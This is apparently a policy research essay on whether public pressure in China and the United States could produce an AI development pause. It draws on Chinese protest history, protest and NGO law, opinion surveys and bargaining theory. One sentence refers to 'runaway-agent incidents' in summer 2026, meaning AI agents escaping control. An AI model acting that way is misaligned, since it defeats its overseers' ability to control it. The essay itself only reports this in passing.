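The two nuclear protests quickly succeeded. At Heshan, in the southern province of Guangdong, officials had allowed ten days for comments on whether the 37 billion yuan (roughly $6 billion) plant might cause social unrest, and hundreds of people marched in protest. Lianyungang, a port in Jiangsu, was only one candidate site for a much larger Franco-Chinese plant. But China's nuclear programme continued. The state nuclear company was already building a smaller reprocessing plant in Gansu, a thinly populated province in the north-west, and later started a second one there.

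The campaign for cleaner air affected national policy. In 2011 Beijing's official figures left out the fine particles that do the most harm to the lungs, while the US embassy published its own readings of them. The property developer Pan Shiyi polled his millions of Weibo followers, who overwhelmingly wanted an official standard for these particles, and in 2012 the government adopted one. A 2013 plan required the region around Beijing to cut fine-particle levels by a quarter in five years, and the capital exceeded that target. Officials also had their own reason to act, because they breathed the same air. Still, when the journalist Chai Jing released a documentary about smog in 2015, censors removed it after more than 100 million views, even though the environment minister had praised it.

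Genetically modified food is a better comparison for AI, since the feared harm is invisible and scientists disagreed with much of the public. In 2009 the agriculture ministry issued safety certificates for two types of rice and one of maize. Opponents said the crops were unsafe, and some called them an American plot. Farmers still do not grow the rice commercially. In late 2023, though, the ministry licensed companies to sell modified maize and soya seed. These crops mostly go into animal feed and reduce China's need for imports.

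Public opposition probably explains some of that delay, but the leadership also worried about foreign companies controlling China's seeds, and the country had enough rice without the new varieties. In a 2013 speech, Xi called for boldness in research and caution in spreading the results. China therefore never stopped developing the technology. A similar approach to AI would restrict some products but not the training of frontier systems.

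### Did protests end zero-COVID?

The protests of November 2022 are the best evidence that mass mobilisation can influence China's national leaders. For nearly three years the government had fought COVID-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. On 24 November a fire in a locked-down apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people, and many Chinese believed the lockdown had trapped the victims. Residents marched the next day. The city's party secretary promised to lift the strictest measures in low-risk areas.

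*The A4 Movement* (Thornton, 2023) records that the protests reached at least 39 cities in one weekend. The movement is named after the blank sheets of A4 paper that people held up. It brought together workers who had lost income, tired middle-class residents and students, and Chinese people abroad who spread the news. Some of the crowd in Shanghai called on Xi to step down.

As late as 22 November 2022, the government's pandemic task force insisted that its zero-COVID policy would not change. By 30 November the vice-premier in charge was hinting that it would, and in early December the government ended large-scale lockdowns and compulsory quarantine, according to DW's *How China's COVID protests challenged Xi Jinping* (2022). Asia Society's *One Year on From “White Paper” Protests, Disillusionment With China’s Government Persists* infers from this timing that the White Paper protests had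 "real influence". It adds that hundreds of smaller protests had broken out since June.

Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, treats the protests as a secondary cause of the policy's end. The Omicron variant was spreading despite the restrictions, with more than 4,000 reported infections a day, and manufacturing had shrunk for four months in a row. Pei estimates that the policy had added about 229 billion yuan ($33 billion) to health spending in 2022, most of it charged to local governments that were already short of money. Xi had also just secured a third term at the October party congress, which made it less dangerous for him to admit a change of course. The Standing Committee had already approved a modest relaxation on 10 November. Pei thinks the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. Thornton also thinks they affected the timing but were not the main cause.

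Pei may slightly underrate the effect of the protests. He infers from party documents that Xi decided to end zero-COVID at an unannounced meeting on 27 November, the second day of the large protests. If so, the protests had a considerable effect, because they sped up a major decision. Xi had been loosening the rules step by step, but he then gave up the whole policy at the start of winter, with hospitals unprepared. By one official estimate, the virus then infected 80% of the population in about six weeks.

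But the protesters opposed a policy that was failing by its own standard and costing the state a lot of money. That has not been true of China's AI programme so far. The authorities also combined the concession with punishment. On 28 November the party's security chief called for a crackdown on "hostile forces", and police later held several participants for months, including Cao Zhixin, an editor at a university press.

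### When the leadership gives way

The cases only partly support the idea that Beijing concedes on visible local harms and refuses on programmes it considers strategic. It also gave ground on smog and zero-COVID lockdowns, which were national problems, and on genetic modification, which people cannot see. Zero-COVID was also Xi's signature policy.

A better predictor is whether the leadership could concede without giving up something it wanted more. It could move a nuclear plant to a remote province. Cleaner air and open cities served aims it already had, and it could do without modified rice. This also explains the refusal in Wuhan, where a taxi company asked the transport authorities to limit the robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu. The taxi company complained that some of its cars stood idle because driverless rides cost so much less. A limit would have held back an industry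 that both the city and Beijing were promoting.

The evidence for this rule is thin because it comes from a few famous disputes, and protests that failed early leave little trace. China publishes no official protest statistics, so Qin and colleagues had to rely on records from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster.

Nuclear power is also a partial exception. Days after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the Chinese government suspended approvals for new reactors, even though the leadership valued the nuclear programme. When it resumed approvals in late 2012, it scaled back the programme and kept the ban on inland reactors, which some scientists and at least one county government had opposed. But a disaster abroad prompted the suspension, and the influential critics were mostly insiders.

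### Where frontier AI falls

AI falls on both sides of this divide. Many of its uses cause harm that people can see or feel, and the authorities have already responded to harm of this kind. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an article, read by millions, describing how delivery apps kept shortening the time they allowed for deliveries, so that riders ran red lights to avoid fines. In 2021 regulators told the platforms to stop using the strictest algorithms to judge riders, and rules in force since March 2022 require companies that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest.

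Individuals who lost their jobs to AI have won similar relief. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration ruling in favour of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer switched to AI and dismissed him. The panel found the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt the technology and could not pass the cost on to him. Such compensation makes adopting AI a little more expensive but does not slow the development of more capable systems.

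The government is less likely to respond to public pressure over the training of AI systems. Training harms nobody in particular at the time, so there are no obvious victims to protest. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China a world centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the leadership regards AI as a source of both growth and military strength. A pause would require it to give up progress towards those goals. These cases suggest that public pressure in China is likely to produce safer products and some protection for workers, but unlikely to produce a pause.

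A visible AI disaster or mass unemployment could change that. A disaster might do for frontier AI what Fukushima did for reactors. Mass unemployment would give laid-off workers in many cities a shared grievance, as lockdowns did for the people under them. Neither development would necessarily lead to a limit on training. Laid-off workers would probably want jobs or money, and the government could offer both while continuing its AI programme.

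### What the law allows

China's constitution promises freedom of assembly, but a 1989 law requires organisers to get permission from the police, who rarely grant it for anything political. A group that wants legal status usually needs a state or party body to sponsor it before the civil affairs authorities will register it. The authorities can shut down unregistered groups.

Foreign groups face further restrictions under a law in force since January 2017. A foreign NGO must either register an office with the police, which again requires an official Chinese sponsor, or find a Chinese partner and file its plans for a temporary project. It may work in fields such as science, health and environmental protection, but it may not engage in or fund political activities, which the law does not define. Police can question its staff, inspect its premises and look into its bank accounts.

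The law also bars Chinese citizens from taking money from an unregistered foreign NGO, or acting for it, to carry out activities in China. A group like PauseAI is very unlikely to find an official sponsor for a campaign against national AI policy, and without one, a volunteer in Shanghai who accepted its money to organise a petition would be breaking the law. Penalties under this law include up to ten days in detention for serious cases, but prosecutors can bring much heavier charges. They often charge activists with "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence. That offence and inciting subversion each carry up to five years in prison, with longer terms for leaders.

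A popular or harmless cause gives organisers little protection. In March 2015 police detained five feminists who were planning to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport in several cities. The government did not oppose that message, and it passed a law against domestic violence the same year, but police held the women for 37 days. Chen Guojiang, a delivery rider who ran an online network for other riders, spent most of 2021 in detention while regulators were adopting rules that addressed many of the riders' complaints. Qin and colleagues describe a general risk that organisers can lose their jobs or go to jail even when the authorities accept some of their demands.

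A Chinese AI researcher would have still more to lose. China's counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security even if they are not classified. Details of a laboratory's training runs could easily qualify, so passing them to foreign campaigners might count as spying. Official suspicion of foreigners adds to the risk. After the 2022 protests, officials looked for "foreign forces" behind them, although Thornton finds it unlikely that the protesters had a larger anti-state agenda. A campaign with foreign links would confirm that suspicion and could discredit Chinese people who have the same concerns.

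The NGO law exempts exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, hospitals and scientific institutes, which fall under separate rules. A Chinese professor can therefore discuss the dangers of frontier AI with foreign colleagues, usually with his university's approval, though he could not lawfully organise a march about them.

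## What do the Chinese and American publics want done about AI?

Chinese law leaves almost no room to campaign for a pause in AI development, and surveys offer little evidence that ordinary Chinese people would ask for one if their leaders had to listen. Most Chinese respondents want the government to regulate AI, but only about a third of those asked about a pause wanted one. Americans are more worried, and in September 2026 more than three quarters wanted to pause or slow the development of powerful systems.

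### Support for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Center for Long-Term AI, a research group in Beijing, surveyed people in China about the idea. In April 2024 two researchers affiliated with Peking University asked a similar question of 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua, China's two most prestigious universities.

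The closest recent American equivalent is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report on the poll, includes the answers about the pace of development.

| Who answered | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese respondents, 2023 | Pause training above GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.4% for; 5.65% for pausing all research on large models |
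| Students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, April 2024 | Pause large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against, 21% neutral or unsure |
| Americans, 2023 (YouGov, two wordings) | Pause some kinds of AI development for six months | 58–61% for, 19–23% against |
| Americans, September 2026 (Quinnipiac) | Pause, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% speed up |

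Quinnipiac offered a slowdown as an alternative to a pause, and many Americans who would have accepted a pause probably chose the slowdown, so support for a pause has not necessarily halved since 2023. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 interviews in mid-September, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaign for a full halt would therefore ask for more than most Americans want, though it would probably get wide sympathy.

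The students' answers are more discouraging for campaigners. More students opposed a worldwide pause than supported it, even though China would not have been stopping alone. However, the students don't represent the country. The researchers recruited them through online forums open only to current students and paid them up to 20 yuan each.

Students at elite universities may also worry less about AI than other people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper about a Harvard event, compares answers to a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with it. In 2024, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

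Chinese respondents were much more in favour of rules. In the Center for Long-Term AI's survey, 90.81% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. Among the students, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, although 80% expected it to do more good than harm. Nobody seems to know how many Chinese people would favour government regulation of new technology in general, so the 85% may reflect confidence in the state as much as concern about AI.

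Americans also want rules. According to Quinnipiac, 86% support making AI companies meet independent safety standards. But support for a particular proposal varies with its wording. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 survey in which 1,007 likely voters answered eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, with support ranging from 59% to 78%. The institute favours regulation, but it published the low figure along with the high one.

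Given current opinion in China, stronger public pressure there would probably lead to more product rules like those Beijing has already conceded, but not to a demand to stop training frontier systems.

### Are Chinese people worried about catastrophe?

PauseAI describes the Chinese public as optimistic about AI in general but sharply concerned about catastrophic risks. Polls consistently show this optimism. More than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in Qian's *China’s AI optimism isn’t what it seems*. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives a lower figure of 69% without naming the survey.

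The evidence for sharp concern is weaker. The best figures are in *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The centre surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025, and they rated 17 possible threats to China from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

Respondents gave "uncontrolled" general AI or superintelligence a threat score of 2.86, which ranked thirteenth. About 30% rated the threat high or very high, and about 38% rated it low or very low. Strategic competition with the United States ranked first at 3.60. The use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields scored 3.05, slightly above climate change. Respondents still rated uncontrolled AI as a greater threat than nuclear war or terrorism, so they do not dismiss it.

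The students were even less worried. Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and 64% disagreed. They also ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) as the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans also ranked it last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a similar question, so the low ranking is not unique to China.

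One result favours PauseAI. Asked which AI risk concerned them most, the students chose existential risk second most often, after surveillance, which 27% chose.

A substantial minority of Chinese people seem moderately concerned about catastrophe. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. People more readily say they are concerned than rate a threat as high, so the true gap is probably smaller than the one between these figures. The Chinese figures also predate the runaway-agent incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds.

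Trust in the state may explain why concern about AI in China does not lead to demands for a pause. In a survey by the consultancy Edelman, 86% of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do the right thing, against 39% of Americans (*Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, a Slovene report of a CNN story). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNN that people in China strongly believe the government would step in if something went seriously wrong.

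### Worry about jobs

Worry about jobs is more likely than worry about extinction to cause public pressure, but surveys in China differ on how worried people are. A 2026 University College London survey reportedly found that fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents were worried about their jobs. In a Tencent Research Institute survey of more than 3,000 Chinese internet users, nearly 80% feared that AI would devalue their professional skills, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*. The article also mentions a 2025 report in the party newspaper People's Daily, in which about 72% of young respondents were worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology".

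Differences between the questions probably explain part of this disagreement. Someone can fear that her skills will lose value without expecting to be laid off, and the People's Daily item combined AI with the general shortage of good jobs. Internet users and young people are also more exposed to AI than the average worker. Today's AI is less of a threat to jobs that require physical presence, which ChinaTalk estimates make up about 72% of jobs in China and 47% in the United States.

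People can fear AI and still be willing to use it. HK01's *城大調查：港人用AI意願上升 逾半憂工作遭代 醫療傾向醫生主導* (2026) reports on a City University of Hong Kong survey of Hong Kong residents, conducted in three rounds up to July 2026. Willingness to use AI rose from 67% to 78%, yet 54% of the 1,362 people in the last round feared that it would replace them at work. Hong Kong's economy differs from the mainland's, but there is no obvious reason why mainlanders could not hold both attitudes.

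Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that much Chinese enthusiasm for AI is a way of coping with fear. In her account, repeated upheaval taught people that adapting was the only response the authorities would permit. More than 24 million workers, for example, had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. If Qian is right, a worker who rushes to learn AI tools may be as frightened as an American who wants them banned. Her argument is plausible, but it is an interpretation of history, and testing it would require a survey that asks the same people about both fear and enthusiasm.

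In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

### How far can polls under censorship be trusted?

Foreign researchers can survey people in China only through a licensed Chinese company and with the authorities' approval, so some questions are never put to the public. Chinese institutions also have their own interests. The Center for International Security and Strategy, for example, lists explaining China's policy positions to the world among its objectives.

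Respondents may also hide what they think. Someone who suspects the authorities can trace her answers has good reason to say she supports the party. Researchers use a method called a list experiment to get around this fear.

Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people think China should stop training more powerful AI even if the United States carries on. She divides 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and each person reports only how many of them he agrees with. The average is 1.7. The other group sees the same three statements plus the one about AI, and its average is 2.0. Because chance alone decided who went into which group, both should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The difference must then come from the extra statement:

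2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3, so about 30% agree with it.

The pollster cannot tell what a particular person thinks about AI unless that person agrees with all four statements or none. If only 10% had agreed when she asked directly, she would conclude that about 20% had hidden their view. However, with groups of this size, chance could easily shift the estimate by 11 points in either direction.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, used list experiments to measure support for the Chinese Communist Party. More than 90% of respondents expressed support when asked directly, but estimated support in the list experiments was between 50% and 70%. They consider even this an upper limit, because some people may not trust the list format either. They also estimated that fear of repression keeps about 40% of citizens from joining protests against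 the regime, and advised scholars to stop measuring political opinions in China with direct questions.

People hiding their views may not explain the whole gap. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, who used list experiments to study Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia, cautioned in 2023 that the method can understate support even when people have nothing to hide. Still, the Chinese gap is large, and it casts doubt on Edelman's figure of 86% for trust in the government, which came from a direct question.

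It is hard to say how much of this carries over to AI, because nobody seems to have published a list experiment on Chinese AI policy. If Chinese people concealed support for a pause as often as Carter and colleagues think they conceal opposition to the party, actual support among the students could be well over half.

I doubt the gap is that large, because AI policy was a much safer subject in 2023 and 2024 than the party's right to rule. More than a third of the students backed a pause that their government had never endorsed, and many named surveillance as their main worry although the Chinese state uses it heavily, so they were not saying only what officials want to hear. Still, agreeing with national strategy is the safe answer, so support for restraint is probably somewhat higher than the surveys suggest.

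Honest survey answers also depend on what people have read. Censors remove calls for collective action, and state media present AI mainly as a source of growth and pride. A respondent who says AI poses no danger may mean it but never have come across the opposing argument. If Chinese citizens ever gained real influence over their government, they would probably gain a freer press too, and their opinions could then change a good deal, though today's surveys can't establish in which direction.

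### What happens when the rival comes up

Mentioning China raises Americans' support for fast AI development, though not enough to make it a majority view. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. It then repeated the question after asking them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support rose by 14 points, to 33%. The poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, so some of the increase may come from respondents guessing which answer the pollsters wanted. The poll is also at least two years old.

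Americans usually choose safety when pollsters make them choose between AI safety and leadership. In April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026). But people also want to lead, so a politician could cite polls in support of either policy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% said safety should come before staying ahead, and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China. Most respondents to the CBS News poll wanted AI development to slow down but also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

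Americans give competition with China over AI a lower priority than AI companies and the president do. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

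Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and it rose from 26% among adults under 30 to 56% among those 65 and over, who vote more reliably. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. A president who argued that a pause would protect an American lead would have to convince most voters that the United States is ahead.

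No pollster appears to have asked both publics whether they would accept a pause binding both countries. The closest American evidence concerns weapons. University of Maryland researchers gave people arguments for and against a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, including the argument that enemies who kept such weapons could gain the upper hand. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work for the treaty and for an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. In an earlier poll for the AI Policy Institute, 59% of voters supported a US–Chinese agreement to ban AI in drone warfare, and 20% opposed it.

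Americans like the idea of such agreements, but 74% of respondents in the America's New Majority Project poll did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international limit on AI, including two thirds of Democrats. Support for a treaty could therefore fall quickly once opponents raised the risk of cheating.

Chinese opinion about the United States is at least as suspicious. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Threat and Opportunity*, surveyed 2,506 adults between October 2025 and January 2026 through a Chinese company's online panel. They found that 73% agreed that "the United States poses a threat to China's national security", up from 61% in the summer of 2025. Yet 68% thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation, and 71% in global security. The question did not mention AI safety, and people who saw a common interest in innovation could just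 as well have been thinking of buying American chips.

Chinese attitudes to the United States can also change with the news. The Center for International Security and Strategy gave some respondents articles about US–China trade before asking about the United States. People who read no articles rated the country 41 out of 100. The rating was 35 among those who read negative articles, 48 among those who read positive ones, and 50 among those who read neutral ones. The neutral result suggests that even a plain account was more favorable to the United States than the news people normally see. The positive articles also lowered "complete support" for trade retaliation from 56% to 49%. Since the state controls most Chinese news, the leadership could use this effect to prepare the public for an agreement or to turn the public against one.

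An American proposal to pause the training of stronger AI would start at a disadvantage, because it would fit the belief that the United States is trying to contain China's development. In the centre's survey, 79% agreed with that statement. The students were more open to working together, with 61% saying that AI would not develop safely without US–China cooperation and 26% saying that it would.

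## How does opinion at home affect bargaining between governments?

Leaders who negotiate abroad have to get the result accepted at home. Public pressure can therefore enable, tighten or prevent an agreement between the United States and China. The effect depends largely on what the other government would accept.

### Two negotiations at once

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international talks as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at the first level, and at the second each must win acceptance at home, which Putnam calls ratification. Ratification covers more than a vote in parliament, because ministries, armies, businesses or trade unions can also refuse to go along with an agreement. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. China also has a second level, made up mainly of party leaders,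 ministries and generals.

A government's win-set is the set of agreements it could get accepted at home in a yes-or-no decision. The decision is yes-or-no because neither side can amend the text at home without reopening the talks. A deal is possible only where the two governments' win-sets overlap.

Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn economic summit. West Germany agreed to extra government stimulus worth 1% of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out almost all of the package. In each country, a powerful minority inside the government had already wanted the policy but was losing the argument. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, publicly posed as reluctant and "let himself be pushed" into something he privately favoured. American negotiators sometimes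 invited foreign officials to press Washington harder about its oil imports.

Putnam concluded that foreign demands were necessary for these changes but would have failed without allies inside each government. An AI limit would probably need similar allies in Washington and Beijing. An American proposal could help senior Chinese officials win an internal argument for a limit, but only if some of them already want one.

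### An invented example

A scale of possible agreements could run from 0, meaning no limit on frontier AI, to 100, meaning a verified halt. An agreement at 5 might be a hotline and some shared safety information, and one at 45 might be a cap on the size of training runs, checked by inspections.

| Situation | US accepts | China accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| China wants a strong limit | 0–30 | 40–60 | None |
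| The same, after pressure raises the US maximum | 0–50 | 40–60 | 40–50 |
| China wants almost no limit | 0–30 | 0–10 | 0–10 |
| The same, after pressure raises the US minimum | 20–30 | 0–10 | None |
| China would accept a moderate limit | 0–30 | 0–25 | 0–25 |
| The same, after pressure raises the US minimum | 20–30 | 0–25 | 20–25 |

If China wants a strong limit, the American government is the obstacle. Campaigners who persuade American voters and senators to accept limits up to 50 make a deal possible without influencing anyone in Beijing.

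If China accepts only 0–10, a weak deal is available from the start. But if campaigners then convince American voters that weak deals are worthless, no president can sign anything below 20. The two countries end up with no agreement and lose the hotline as well.

The same campaign would succeed if China could accept up to 25. The American negotiator could honestly say that anything below 20 would fail at home, and the two governments would have to settle between 20 and 25. Putnam notes that American officials used this tactic in the 1970s, when the Secretary of State warned Panama that a canal treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

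Raising the minimum that Americans would accept can rule out a deal, but raising the maximum never does. Campaigners cannot easily tell whether a higher minimum would rule one out, because they don't know what Beijing would accept. Diplomats may not know either. The negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about other countries' domestic politics.

A real campaign would probably raise both numbers. Since more Americans want to slow AI development than to pause it, most voters would presumably accept a partial limit. The danger of a high minimum comes more from committed activists, who might attack a modest agreement as a betrayal and persuade a few senators to vote against it.

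### The cost of being known to need a deal

A government that can accept many different agreements finds it easier to reach one, but the other side can also press it for more concessions. This pressure is stronger if the other side knows that a leader would lose popularity or office by failing to reach an agreement, because it can then hold out for more. Putnam cites the Vietnam War, when discontent in the United States affected the terms that American negotiators obtained in Paris.

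Suppose American voters badly wanted an AI treaty before an election. Beijing could wait, then ask for looser export controls on advanced chips in return for its signature. Those chips would help China train larger systems if the treaty later collapsed. A campaign for a treaty could therefore succeed and still leave the United States with a worse bargain, even by the campaigners' own standards.

Leaders of dictatorships need approval from fewer people than democratic leaders do, which tends to widen the range of deals they can accept. But their diplomats cannot easily claim that public opinion prevents a concession, which weakens their bargaining position. This gives Beijing a reason to appear more constrained by public opinion than it is.

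### Which people a campaign brings in

People at home judge an agreement by comparing it with having no agreement. The less they think failure would hurt them, the fewer agreements they will accept. A campaign's message to its supporters therefore matters as much as their number. From the same evidence about risk, supporters could learn that an unrestrained AI race is dangerous, which gives them a reason to accept a wide range of limits, or that only a complete halt is safe, which gives them a reason to reject most limits.

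Publicity also attracts opponents. Putnam observes that when an issue becomes political, it often draws in groups who worry less about the talks failing. This seems to have made both sides less flexible in the Panama Canal negotiations. A public argument about AI limits could draw in chip exporters, investors and people who oppose any agreement with China.

A divided country can sometimes choose from more deals than a united one. Suppose 45 senators would accept only a cap on training runs, 45 would accept only rules on military AI, and 10 would accept either. Each proposal has 55 votes, so a negotiator could agree to either one. If 90 senators would accept only the cap and 10 would accept either, the negotiator could agree only to the cap.

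Putnam's version of this example assumes a simple majority decides. A treaty needs 67 votes, so both proposals would fail in the divided Senate, while the cap would pass with all 100 votes in the united one. Division therefore helps a president who needs only a majority in Congress to support an executive agreement. Campaigners who want a treaty would do better to unite people behind one demand, if Beijing can accept it.

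Even an agreement that everyone at home would accept can fail if the leader dislikes it. In 1919 perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate favoured the Treaty of Versailles with some reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted. Woodrow Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador "I shall consent to nothing". A movement can make such a refusal more politically damaging, but that may not deter a president who cannot run again.

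### Public threats and promises

Public opinion also affects whether governments believe each other. Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public commitment. Suppose a president threatens to end all chip sales to China unless it accepts an AI limit. Carrying out the threat would hurt him through lost exports, and quietly dropping it would not hurt him, so Beijing expects him to drop it. If he makes the threat on television, and voters would punish a retreat severely enough to outweigh the lost exports, he is better off carrying it out, and Beijing has reason to believe him.

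In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. Backing down does a leader more political damage the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who keeps going anyway reveals that he cares about the issue, so each side learns how far the other will go. Fearon expected democracies to send clearer signals than autocracies because their leaders face stronger audiences at home.

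Jessica Weeks disputed the last point in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argued that an autocrat faces audience costs if three conditions hold:

- people around him can cooperate to remove him and expect to keep their own positions afterwards;
- they think worse of him for making a threat and dropping it than for never making it;
- foreigners can see that he is vulnerable.

The Soviet Union after Stalin met these conditions. In 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him after securing the cooperation of the secret police, and most of them stayed in office.

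Weeks tested the idea on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. A believable threat should make the threatened state less likely to respond with military action of its own. After allowing for differences such as military strength and distance, she estimated the chance of such a response at about 27% whether a democracy or a single-party state made the threat. It was 48% for personalist regimes, in which one man controls both the security services and promotions.

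China has a ruling party with established institutions, like the single-party states in Weeks's data. But Xi Jinping ended presidential term limits in 2018 and has removed senior generals he himself had promoted, which looks more like personal rule. If his colleagues can't punish him, he is freer to accept an AI limit, but the Americans have less reason to trust his promise to keep it.

Historians have found less evidence for audience costs than the theory predicts. Marc Trachtenberg, in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found that audience costs were not crucial to the outcome of any. Leaders usually avoid threats that leave no way out, and voters often care more about whether a policy is good than whether a leader has been consistent. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates audience costs for individual countries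 and finds that they have opposing effects. Higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because its opponent expects it to stand firm, but they also deter other countries from starting disputes with it. On balance, the estimates suggest that higher audience costs make the world more peaceful.

The same reasoning applies to promises, which matter more than threats for an AI agreement. Putnam distinguishes a government that chooses to break its word from one that cannot keep it because people at home refuse to go along. The American system makes the second kind of failure likely, so foreign governments are wary. A large group of American voters who cared about an AI limit would make it politically riskier for the next president to abandon the agreement. Beijing would then have more reason to believe the promise, even if the voters had no influence on Beijing's policy. However,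 voters can punish only a breach they know about.

### Nationalist protest in China

Chinese leaders can show foreigners that opinion at home constrains them by letting nationalists demonstrate. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that such protests are informative because they are risky for the government and hard to stop. A crowd that begins by attacking foreigners may turn on its own leaders for being weak. Allowing the crowd to gather therefore makes a concession more dangerous for the government, while stopping it signals that the government wants to settle.

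Weiss compared two crises between China and the United States. In May 1999 American aircraft in a NATO operation bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Chinese government allowed large demonstrations, and students threw stones at the American embassy. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died. The public was angry again, but the authorities prevented street protests and released the American crew after 11 days. Weiss's book *Powerful Patriots* (2014) extends the argument to protests against Japan.

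Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that online anger can make a government's threats more effective even without street protests. In 2012 China and the Philippines confronted each other at Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both claim. Chubb thinks a wave of online nationalism drew attention to China's threats and helped deter the Philippines from resisting when China seized the reef. Because the Chinese government was visibly managing the anger, the Philippines could also expect China to hold back if the Philippines did not resist.

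Foreigners don't always interpret public anger in China as Beijing intends. They may take it for a bluff or an attempt to distract people from problems at home. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes the role of public opinion in China's foreign policy as apparently counterproductive and recommends that governments discuss it with each other.

In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) used two survey experiments on territorial and maritime disputes to test how much ordinary people in China punish their government for inconsistency. One experiment described a hypothetical dispute, and the other reminded some respondents of selected recent events. The researchers varied what people read about the government's words and actions, then compared how much they approved of its performance.

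People disapproved more when the government explicitly threatened to use force and then did nothing, but they approved of vague threats that it never carried out. They also approved more when the message presented restraint as a route to later success, or when it stressed China's past suffering at the hands of foreign powers. Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen (2018) found similar disapproval in experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults. Their respondents disapproved of empty threats and unkept commitments, including one about UN peacekeeping, because they worried about China's international reputation.

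These results suggest that Chinese public opinion would not prevent an AI agreement if the leadership wanted one. Xi could talk tough about American chip controls, accept a limit on China's AI, and present it as patience that would pay off later. He would have less freedom if he had publicly and specifically promised never to accept such a limit. Li and Chen's findings suggest that if China signed an agreement and then broke it, some citizens who heard about it would disapprove.

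All of this evidence is about opinion that the state allows people to express. Beijing could encourage nationalist anger over chips to strengthen its position in AI talks, then calm it before signing. Protests demanding that China slow its own AI programme would be much less useful to Beijing, since they would strengthen the American side.

### Why private diplomacy can work

In *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), Shuhei Kurizaki explained why leaders often make important threats in private, even if public threats are more believable. Earlier models dealt mainly with the audience of the leader who makes the threat. Kurizaki added an audience for the leader who receives it, and who may look weak at home if he gives in.

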